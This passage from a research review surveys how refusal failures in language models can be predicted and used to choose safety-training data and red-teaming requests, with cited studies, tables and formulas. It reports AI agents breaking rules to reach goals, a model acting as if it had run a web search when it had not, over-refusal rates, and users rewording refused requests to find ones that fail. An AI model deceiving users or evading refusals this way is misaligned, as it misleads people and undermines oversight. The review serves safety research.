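Some measures of distance are more likely than others to improve the regression's predictions. A language's share of web text can't improve them once the regression has a separate coefficient for each language, because the share is the same for every request in that language. It could still help with languages missing from the regression's data. Embedding distance and perplexity vary between requests, so they could explain some of the large differences that remain between requests with the same listed properties. The harmfulness score might predict best, but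 it partly measures the model's own reaction to the request, so it would not show that distance caused the failure.

Researchers can test this on models with public training data. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction of one such model, the small OLMo 2 1B, back to the refusals it had learned from. Researchers could use the same data to measure how far each test request lies from the nearest refusal example. Some closed models may have few failures to predict, at least on plain requests. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, GPT-5.4 mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful requests in every mixture of languages tested.

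## How well can failures on new requests be predicted?

Statistical models predict refusal failures well when researchers already have replies to the same requests from other AI models or in other languages. The evidence is much thinner for requests that no model has answered yet. Prediction gets harder in roughly this order:

- The request is new, but the data cover its subject, its language and the AI model.
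- The language or subject is new, so its effect has to be inferred from others.
- The AI model is new, and whatever predicted failure on older models may not do so on this one.
- Users adapt to the model's defences, so the requests themselves change.

### Withholding a language or a model family

Zhang and colleagues tested how well their multilingual item response model predicts replies it was not fitted to. They withheld a random 20% of the data, then all data for one language, then all data for one developer's models. The table gives the average AUC, with simple failure rates as baselines.

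| Predictor | Random 20% withheld | Language withheld | Developer's models withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full item response model | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |
| Same, without the gaps for one request in one language (τ) | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Failure rate for the request in that language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Failure rate for the AI model in that language | 0.711 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Failure rate for the AI model | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
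| Failure rate for the language | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.541 |

Pooling the random splits gives an AUC of 0.940, but this is the easiest of the three tests. For most missing replies, the data included the same model's reply to the same request in the same language at another sampling setting.

Withholding a language removes information about that language's difficulty, how safe each AI model is in it, and which requests are unusually risky in it. The prediction then depends on the AI model's general safety and the request's difficulty and discrimination, all estimated from the other nine languages, so τ makes no difference in that column. The AUC ranged from 0.765 to 0.910, depending on the language withheld.

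The language-based baselines fall to 0.500 because they have no data for the missing language, so beating them proves little. A fairer comparison would use each request's average failure rate in the other nine languages, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. The score of 0.875 is good evidence that requests risky in some languages tend to be risky in a new one, but it doesn't show that predicting this requires item response theory.

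When the data include none of a developer's models, those models' general level of safety is unknown. The full model then predicts their failures less accurately than the rate at which other developers' models failed on the same request in the same language.

None of these tests withheld a request, and a new request's difficulty and discrimination are unknown. A predictor that gave every new request average values could still rank AI models and languages, but it couldn't distinguish between two new requests in the same language. Zhang and colleagues didn't withhold a subject either. Their main data had a single dominant factor, which suggests that predictions might carry over to a new subject, but that factor was only barely dominant on their second benchmark.

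### Requests that no model has answered

One way to fill the gap is to estimate a request's difficulty from its text. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) does this for test questions in general. It trains a predictor that uses a question's embedding to estimate its difficulty, even if no model has answered the question yet.

A short list of properties may not be enough to predict failures on harmful requests. In Van Doren and Ford's regression, harmful requests with the same listed properties still differed greatly. In the cyber-defence study, embeddings of whole prompts also predicted refusals much better than security vocabulary and claims of authorisation did.

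Another option is to have the AI model predict its own refusals. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, wrote 300 requests on ten subjects at five levels of harm, plus two paraphrases of each. Four models first predicted whether they would refuse each version, then received that version in a new conversation. The table shows how often the predictions were correct, grouped by how often the model refused the request's three versions.

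| Share of versions refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

The models predicted their behaviour well when it was consistent and much less well when it varied. Gondil used three versions of each request, so the refusal rate for a request could normally be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This design almost rules out rates between 40% and 60%, so the near absence of such rates is little evidence for Gondil's conclusion that behaviour is rarely ambiguous.

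Gondil gives accuracy by harm level only for Sonnet 4. Accuracy was 91.0% on borderline requests (level 3) and 79.3% on likely harmful ones (level 4). The total number of errors implies about 99% for the other three levels combined.

Self-prediction was worse than a constant guess at level 3 but added useful information at level 4. The refusal rate in the study was only 0.3% at level 3. If that applies to Sonnet 4, always guessing that the model would answer would have been right 99.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the model's own predictions. At level 4, the refusal rate was 57%, so always guessing refusal would have been right 57% of the time.

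Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted an answer 3 times. On a harmful request, a wrongly predicted refusal is the more dangerous error, because a developer relying on the prediction would expect the model to be safe.

The study measured refusal, though, and many of the answered requests were harmless. The results also depend on how partial refusals count. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%.

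### New AI models

Researchers can estimate a new model's general safety from a small number of replies. In tests on groups of ten held-out models, Spagliardi and colleagues chose each request according to the model's earlier replies. On the benchmarks where this worked, they needed at least 80% fewer requests to rank the models, and their ranking correlated above 0.90 with the full benchmark's. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen requests were enough to estimate a new model's score on several benchmarks. Both methods predict a model's overall performance and assume that requests difficult for older models are also difficult for the new one.

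A model's failures can also help predict those of its successor. Al Hasan and Biswas found that behaviour was more stable within model families than across families. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal on one benchmark rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and unsafe replies stayed below 0.12%.

Other updates have changed behaviour much more. Ford and colleagues found that newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer standard refusals than the versions they replaced. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios, which measure whether an AI agent breaks rules to reach a goal. The violation rate was 22.8 percentage points higher for the newer Grok model and 14.9 points higher for the newer GPT model. The changes for Kimi, Qwen and Claude Opus could have been due to chance.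 These results show that a newer model can be less safe than its predecessor on the same tests, although the violations aren't refusal failures.

A signal may also predict failures in every model even if it affects refusals differently across models. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a weaker internal refusal signal predicted unsafe tool use in every model studied, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. Yet removing that signal made Command-R refuse fewer harmful requests and made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. A developer could use the signal to find likely failures in all these models, but strengthening it might not prevent them.

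#### Forecasts before release

OpenAI has tested forecasts of how often its new models would misbehave in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the rate after release. They tracked 20 categories, covering disallowed content and misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

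The simulation's forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are thousands of times more common than others, so just knowing which ones are common would produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more useful when behaviour changed, beating that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across releases, they predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time.

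The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't match the real system closely enough. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

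The rate of failures per conversation depends on how often people make harmful requests and how often the model fails on them. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request and the model fails on 2% of these requests, the rate is two failures per 100,000 conversations. A forecast of this rate can be accurate without identifying which requests cause the failures.

### Forecasting rare failures

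A test of 1,000 requests will probably miss a failure that affects one request in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures by measuring how close each test request comes to causing one. Their measure is the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a single reply to the request shows the unwanted behaviour.

The highest *p* in a set of requests tends to rise as the set gets larger. To extrapolate this rise, Jones and colleagues convert each *p* into a score,

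ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which increases with *p*. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share *S* of requests scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one request in *n* exceeds, and reversing the conversion gives the corresponding probability:

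*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a* and *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, 1 in 100 has a *p* above 0.01% and 1 in 1,000 has a *p* above 0.1%. A line through just these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies −log *p* by 0.75.

| Number of requests | Highest *p* to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
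| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

A test with one reply per request would probably have recorded no failures, but the forecast is that 100,000 requests will include one that fails about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts of the highest *p* were this close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, but a popular model may receive billions of requests.

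Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling thousands of full replies takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of any harmful reply, using a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the model. They also showed that testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes get a harmful reply. With one reply per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 direct requests. With 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

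If *F* is the share of requests whose *p* is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests has a *p* above it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. With *F* at 99.9% and 1,000 new requests, that chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and accurately forecast the risk in the other 70%. But the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and they split it at random. Nearly every request in the 70% was therefore a rewording of a request that also appeared in the 30%, which makes the forecast much easier.

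#### When the test requests don't match real use

The extrapolation assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the forecast can be wrong even when the test is a fair sample. A rare type of request may appear many times among a million requests but never in a test of 1,000. If the model is especially likely to fail on that type, the forecast will be too low.

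They tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, forecasting the highest probability, among later prompts, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though there were only about eight times as many later prompts as test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make such forecasts more accurate. This training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in two artificial tasks, but it helped much less on toxic prompts.

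Old conversations can still be a useful substitute for current ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had recent OpenAI models reply to public conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the resulting failure rates were within a factor of about three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories linked to tool use and longer tasks, which are rare in the old conversations, than for the rest.

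#### Rare failures and judge errors

The judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of these failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. The measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, and roughly 11 in 12 recorded failures will be false alarms.

If the same judge labels all the replies, a predictor can score well on held-out tests by learning the judge's consistent mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed well with human labels overall (kappa of 0.80 to 0.83). But among the 100 cases with the largest gaps for one request in one language, different judges disagreed on 17.7% of the replies, compared with 9.8% elsewhere, so some of those gaps may be judge errors.

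### Ranking requests and estimating their risk

A predictor with a high AUC ranks requests well, but its predicted probabilities may not be calibrated. If they are calibrated, about 10% of the requests it gives a 10% chance of failure will fail.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 requests, and the model fails on 10% of group A and 50% of group B, which makes 600 failures in all. Three predictors give these results:

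| Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B | Failures expected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 600 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 5% | 60 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 30% | 600 | 0.50 |

A developer who only wants to know which group to examine first can use either of the predictors with an AUC of 0.74. But one of them underestimates the number of failures tenfold, which could make an unsafe model look ready for release. The predictor that predicts a 30% failure rate for both groups gets the total right but doesn't distinguish between them.

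When predicting their own refusals, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally good at telling the requests they would refuse from those they would answer (*d′* of 3.29 and 3.25). But Llama predicted refusal far too often, so its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 95.7% for Sonnet. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 21.6 percentage points for Llama and 1.7 for Sonnet. At the highest level of stated confidence, Llama was right 76.3% of the time and Sonnet 98.3%.

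Zhang and colleagues' predictions are also more accurate for ranking than for estimating probabilities. Their predicted probabilities of a safe reply typically differed from the observed rates by about 14 percentage points. That error is large, because every configuration outside the Grok family failed on less than 12% of its replies overall. Part of the error is due to chance, though, because each observed rate comes from only ten replies.

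Calibration is hardest to check for the safest models because they rarely fail. On a benchmark of 1,000 requests, Spagliardi and colleagues could distinguish models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999. We can be confident that the second model is safer on these requests, but it failed only once, so its observed failure rate of 0.1% has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003% to 0.6%.

If a new AI model fails more often than older ones but on the same kinds of request, a small labelled sample of its replies can correct the predicted probabilities. If the ranking of requests by how likely the model is to fail on them has also changed, the predictor needs new data about the requests themselves.

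### Users who adapt

The forecasts above treat users' requests as fixed. Jones and colleagues explicitly limit their misuse tests to users who don't adapt. But a user who is refused can change the request and try again, so over time a model may receive more of the requests on which it is likely to fail.

Angell and colleagues asked for ordinary paraphrases that weren't meant to evade refusal, yet these changed some failure probabilities by several orders of magnitude. Suppose safety training fails 0.1% of the time on each of 24 wordings of a request and 20% of the time on a 25th. The average failure rate, 0.9%, may be a good forecast for users who each pick a wording at random, but it is more than 20 times too low for a user who has found the risky wording.

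Acting on predictions can also make them less accurate. If a developer fixes failures on the requests that a predictor ranks as most dangerous, a larger share of the remaining failures will be on requests it ranked as safe. An AUC measured before the fix will then overstate how well the predictor finds the remaining failures. Testing for this would require new requests from people who have had time to work against the improved model, and none of these studies includes such a test.

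## Can predicted failures guide the choice of safety-training data?

Predicted failures can help a developer choose safety-training data, but the class of requests with the highest failure rate isn't always the best one to target. The choice also depends on how often people make such requests, how much harm a failure does, and how many failures the data would remove. Several experiments have chosen or ordered training data by a model's weaknesses, with good results. None tests whether using a regression on a request's properties to choose data works better than spreading the same budget evenly across classes.

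### The value of new data

A rough value for new data on one class of requests is

value = (*n* × *f* × *s* × *r*) / *c*.

- *n* is the number of requests of this class that users make over some period.
- *f* is the failure rate.
- *s* is the severity of a typical failure.
- *r* is the share of failures that the new data would remove.
- *c* is the cost of the data, including writing, checking and any translation.

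The statistical models in the previous section estimate only *f*. The table gives an invented example in which data for each class costs the same.

| Class | Requests | Failure rate | Failures | Severity | Share removable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 1 | 10% | 500 |
| B | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 1 | 60% | 2,400 |
| C | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 1,000 | 20% | 4,000 |

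Safety-training data is most valuable in class C, even though it would prevent only four failures there, class B has the highest failure rate, and class A has the most failures.

This ranking depends heavily on severity, which nobody can measure precisely. Class C is worth four times its severity, so it ranks above class B only if that severity is above 600. At a severity of 100, it is worth only 400 and drops from first place to last. On a scale that stops at 3, like the one ROK-FORTRESS uses to weight its questions, class C would be worth at most 12.

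The failure rate of a rare class is also uncertain. If a developer found two failures in 100 test requests, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 7%. The value of class C could then range from about 480 to 14,000, even if its severity were known exactly.

The values also change as the developer adds data. If each batch removes 20% of the remaining failures in class C, the first four batches are worth 4,000, 3,200, 2,560 and 2,048. The developer should therefore use the first three batches on class C and the fourth on class B.

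### How many failures the data would remove

A high failure rate doesn't show whether more training would help, but a small trial can. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, collect successful attacks on a model from several sources. They then train separate copies of the model on the same number of examples from each source and measure the gain on held-out requests:

gain = failure rate before − failure rate after.

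Dividing the gain by the failure rate before training gives an estimate of *r*. If a trial lowers the failure rate from 40% to 30%, for example, the estimate is 25%. When a source gives a modest gain but has much more data, Zheng and colleagues repeat the trial with more examples.

Across four models, the full method lowered the average failure rate from 86.0% to 31.5% on a multi-turn attack that was absent from training. The main comparisons are with two other training methods, so we can't tell how much the small trials contributed.

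Classes with high failure rates can differ a lot in the share of failures that training can remove. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, preference training lowered the failure rate of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail from 52% to 16% in Korean and from 50% to 23% in Bengali, but only from 38% to 37% in Swahili. On a translated version of AdvBench, the same training lowered the Swahili rate from 49% to 18%. A trial on one set of requests may therefore not predict well how much training will help on another, even in the same language.

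Safety training can make a model more vulnerable to some classes of harmful request. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning for safety. Resistance to attack improved most for harassment and misinformation. For cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and illegal activities, an attacker with a large computing budget could extract harmful replies more efficiently after training than before. The paper suggests that uneven training data caused this, but the evidence it gives comes from other safety datasets, which are uneven.

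### Choosing data by weakness

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* selected training data using its finding that some reasoning models lose their refusal signal just before they answer. A small classifier reads the model's activations and estimates the probability that it will refuse, which the study calls the refusal score. The selection score for a training example is

selection score = highest refusal score during reasoning − refusal score just before the answer.

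A high score means the model seems to recognise the harm but is about to answer anyway. The study trained two models on the 700 highest-scoring examples (about 1.7%) from a set of 40,000. It compared the results with those from training on the full set, on examples chosen by keyword rules, and on examples chosen by a model judge. The table gives failure rates on direct requests from JailbreakBench and on requests from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training data.

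| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B model | JailbreakBench, 7B model | WildJailbreak, 8B model | WildJailbreak, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword rules | About 21,600 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Model judge | About 5,600 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Selection score | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

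The 700 examples provided most of the benefit of the full set, although failure rates were two to six times as high as with the full set. The study didn't test 700 random examples, so it can't show that the selection score was responsible. Random examples might have done nearly as well, since ten examples were enough to make reasoning models refuse effectively in another study described earlier.

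Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared methods of selecting safety examples, using the same number of examples for each method. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples at random, evenly across subjects, or evenly across subjects from only those that refuse a harmful request. The table shows the failure rate on disguised harmful requests, which was about 58% without any safety examples.

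| Safety examples | Random | Even across subjects | Even across subjects, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

An even spread of training data helped a little, mostly with small budgets, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. Choosing only refusals added a further gain of about the same size. The experiment doesn't test selection by predicted failure, because an even spread ignores where the model is weak.

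Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used weakness to order the data instead of selecting it. Before preference training, the model writes its own reply to each request, and its margin on the pair of safe and unsafe replies is

*m* = cos(E(own reply), E(safe reply)) − cos(E(own reply), E(unsafe reply)),

where E is an embedding, as before. A low margin means that the model's own reply is closer to the unsafe one. Training moves in three stages from high margins to low ones, and each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced.

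Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, the failure rate was 9.9% with this method and 23.5% with standard preference training on the same data. On the two models tested with less data, training on 75% of the examples in this order worked at least as well as training on all of them in random order. With 50% of the examples, the method still beat standard training on Llama 3 8B but did worse on Qwen3 8B.

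Kumar and colleagues emphasise that their method helped most on subjects that each made up less than 5% of the training requests. The failure rate on these subjects was 29.7% with standard training and 7.5% with their method, which needed no extra data on them. On the other subjects, the rate fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. The method removed about three quarters of the failures in both groups, so the drop was larger for rare subjects mainly because their failure rate started higher.

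*ARES* (2026) comes closer to allocating data by predicted failure. It starts by generating requests evenly across categories. Each time a request causes a failure, *ARES* raises the chance of generating that kind of request and others in the same category. Like a regression on request properties, this method assumes that when one request causes a failure, related requests tend to do so too.

To test whether a regression can guide the choice of training data, researchers could train copies of one model on equal numbers of examples, chosen by the regression for one copy, evenly across classes for another, and at random for a third. They would need to repeat the training several times, because random selection alone gave noticeably different results in Pham and colleagues' smaller samples. They would also need to measure failures and over-refusal on new requests.

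### Data that helps other languages and subjects

Data for one class can also reduce failures in others. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the share of failures in class *j* that data for class *i* would remove, the value becomes

valueᵢ = (Σⱼ *n*ⱼ × *f*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ × *r*ᵢⱼ) / *c*ᵢ.

In the invented example, suppose that data for class B also removes 10% of the failures in class C. That raises the data's value by 2,000 to 4,400, which makes class B the better choice.

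The 12-language experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues provides estimates of these shares. Before training, their 8-billion-parameter model failed on 54% of requests in Latvian and 75% in English. Training on English examples removed 89% of the Latvian failures, slightly more than the 85% removed by the same number of Latvian examples. Latvian examples removed only 53% of the English failures. For this model, English data was the better choice even for a developer who cared only about Latvian.

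Adding the other 11 languages didn't help this model either. Its average failure rate was 2.5% after training on English alone and 3.5% after training on all 12 languages, which used 12 times as many examples. But the 70-billion-parameter model was much safer after training on all 12, as described earlier, so a developer can't assume that transfer measured on one model will hold for another.

Ivanova found a similar asymmetry in refusal directions. Directions from English and Belarusian affected refusals in the other languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had little or no effect in any language. Ivanova changed the model's activations rather than its training data, but the result also suggests that a language in which the model rarely refuses may be a poor source of refusals for other languages.

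Transfer between subjects can also be strong. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral model that gave unsafe replies to more than 90% of harmful requests. Every version received 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. Depending on the version, the safety examples covered many subjects, only harassment, or only illegal acts.

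Even the least safe of the narrowly trained models gave unsafe replies about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The narrowly trained models also improved on subjects removed from their training data, but models trained on many subjects did better. The safety benchmark contains only harmful requests, so the improvement could partly come from refusing too much. In the experiment described earlier, for example, a model trained only on political manipulation also refused most harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

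*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests why transfer is strong but incomplete. In three models, it found a general signal of harm and signals specific to each subject, which could also cause refusals. Training on one subject may strengthen the general signal while leaving the specific signals for other subjects weak.

Transfer can also level off as the dataset grows. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) separates explicitly harmful requests from those whose harm is implicit. At first, adding explicit examples made the model safer on both kinds. With more of them, safety kept improving on explicit requests but hardly changed on implicit ones.

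### Diminishing returns

The first safety examples usually help most. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, going from 50 to 150 random examples lowered the failure rate by 23 points, while going from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by less than 2. Before adjusting the mixture of safety examples, *Equilibrate RLHF* needed at least 60,000 of them for the best results. After adjusting it, the paper reports what it calls excellent safety with 10,000 explicit and 3,000 implicit examples.

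Adding more safety data from a narrow source can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) added safety examples while training models on mathematics problems. A small number of examples from one safety dataset greatly reduced failures, but adding more sometimes raised the failure rate again. The study suggests that the model overfitted to the few kinds of risk in that dataset.

How quickly returns shrink also depends on the training method. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, in tests on two small models, the amount of data made little difference to its method, in which a model learns from its own replies.

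A developer therefore has to ask how much the next batch of examples would help, rather than how much earlier batches did. If the model still fails often on a class of requests after training on thousands of similar examples, that may be a reason to change the examples or the method.

### Formulaic refusals

A class can also keep failing because the training answers are too alike. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* found that about half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful requests opened with the same few words, while the most common opening among replies to ordinary requests appeared about 1% of the time. As described earlier, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed, unrelated sentence.

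The study then measured the gradient, which is how strongly each kind of answer would change the model's output layer in one training step. Its size was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, 26.2 for a fixed explanation, and 7.3 for answers written for each request. The test used only four harmful requests, and the answers also differed in length, so the results don't show which feature of the answers caused the differences in gradient size.

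A larger experiment tested whether answers written for each request also make models safer. The study trained three models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. One version of the training data paired the harmful requests with stock refusals, and another paired them with answers that explained the harm in each request and offered an alternative. The study then trained all the models further on 10,000 ordinary requests. The table gives the failure rate on AdvBench before and after this second stage.

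| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Specific answers, before | Specific answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Specific answers gave lower failure rates than stock refusals in every case. Only the Llama results clearly support the study's conclusion that specific answers also make safety training last longer. Llama's failure rate rose by 26 points with specific answers and by 38 with stock refusals. The two increases were nearly equal for Mistral, and Qwen's was slightly larger with specific answers.

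In a check on Llama, 20.8% of replies contained usable harmful detail after training on specific answers, compared with 23.5% after training on stock refusals, even though explaining why a request is harmful could reveal something dangerous. Over-refusal was similar in both cases.

*Refuse without Refusal* also found that, with datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples, models trained only on the reasons for declining made fewer false refusals than models trained on refusal statements, whether or not the statements came with reasons. Part of a safety budget may therefore be better spent on improving the training answers than on collecting more requests.

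### Over-refusal, lost ability and overfitting

The value formula leaves out the harm that new data can do. Suppose the data for class C, worth 4,000, also makes the model refuse an additional 0.1% of 10 million harmless requests. If each of those 10,000 refusals counts as 0.4 on the severity scale, they cancel the benefit.

Adding harmful examples is particularly likely to raise over-refusal when the amount of ordinary data stays the same. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers generated training examples from 465 harmful requests instead of 50. The share of general examples fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share removed most of the problem. The test contained only 34 harmless requests, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

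Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can also help, though they take up part of a limited training set. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a set of 2,400 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones that look harmful. They chose the harmful requests to cover as many safety-related features as possible. These features are patterns in a model's activations that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as fraud or biological weapons.

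They compared this set with 2,400 random examples from the collection that supplied their harmful requests. On a Llama model, their set gave an average failure rate of 4.4% and over-refusal of 27.7%, compared with 2.3% and 52.1% for the random examples. On a Qwen model, the rates were 9.7% and 15.9%, compared with 5.1% and 35.4%. Their set roughly halved over-refusal and doubled failures, so which set is better depends on how a developer weighs the two errors. The comparison can't show whether covering more features helped, because the random set also lacked the harmless requests that made up half of their set.

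Safety data can also reduce a model's other abilities. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, training on all 40,000 examples lowered the two models' scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning by 2.0 and 2.5 points, while training on the 700 selected examples lowered them by 1.0 and 0.7. Krasnodębska and colleagues found almost no loss of general knowledge, but training the smaller model only in English made it much less likely to reply in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian when asked in that language.

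Moving data between classes can also make a model less safe on some of them. As described earlier, writing safety examples in mixed grammatical forms made Klerings and colleagues' model safer on questions but less safe on commands. A developer who moves data towards predicted failures needs to keep testing the classes that used to be safe.

Selection can also overfit to the predictor. If a judge wrongly flags many safe replies in one language, a predictor trained on its labels will favour training data in that language, even though it has few real failures. If the same judge then scores the trained model, the developer may not notice the error. A selection score can also favour an irrelevant property, such as length. Li, Yu and colleagues divided the number of new features by the number of words, citing a 2025 finding by Yang and colleagues that longer requests activate more features. Without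 this correction, the trained model did better on disguised requests but worse on simple harmful ones.

Developers can limit this risk by checking the trained model with a different judge and on kinds of requests not used in the selection. They can also spread part of the budget evenly across classes, including those the predictor ranks as safe.

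## Can predicted failures guide red-teaming?

Predicting where a model will fail can help red teamers find more failures with the same number of tests. In one experiment, it found about two and a half times as many hidden failures as random testing on one small model, and nearly twice as many on another. But it can turn up the same few kinds of failure repeatedly, and the measured failure rate will be too high unless researchers correct for how they chose the tests.

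In red-teaming, people or another AI model write requests meant to make a model misbehave. A tester may want to rank models by safety, estimate how often one model fails, or find failures that nobody knew about. To rank models, the tester needs requests that some models refuse and others answer. Estimating a failure rate requires a sample that represents real use, or one whose bias the tester can correct. To find new failures, the tester needs requests that are likely to cause failures and are unlike those already tested.

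### Ranking models with few tests

Adaptive testing uses a model's earlier replies to choose the next request, as some computerised exams do with questions. It relies on the item response model described earlier, with each request's difficulty and discrimination estimated from other models' replies. The procedure is:

1. Start by assuming that the new model is about as safe as the average model.
2. Pick the unused request that would reveal most about a model at that level of safety.
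3. Put the request to the model and judge the reply.
4. Raise the safety estimate after a refusal, or lower it after a failure.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 2 uses a quantity called Fisher information,

I = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*),

where *a* is the request's discrimination and *P* is the predicted probability of refusal. With *a* = 1.5, the information is 0.56 when *P* is 50% and 0.04 when *P* is 98%. One request of the first kind is worth about 13 of the second. A method that ranks models efficiently therefore tends to skip requests on which the model rarely fails. To be as informative at 98% as at 50%, a request would need a discrimination of about 5.4.

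Spagliardi and colleagues used this method in the tests on ten held-out models described earlier. For each of their six benchmarks, the table shows how many requests they needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and the correlation they got from the same number of randomly chosen requests.

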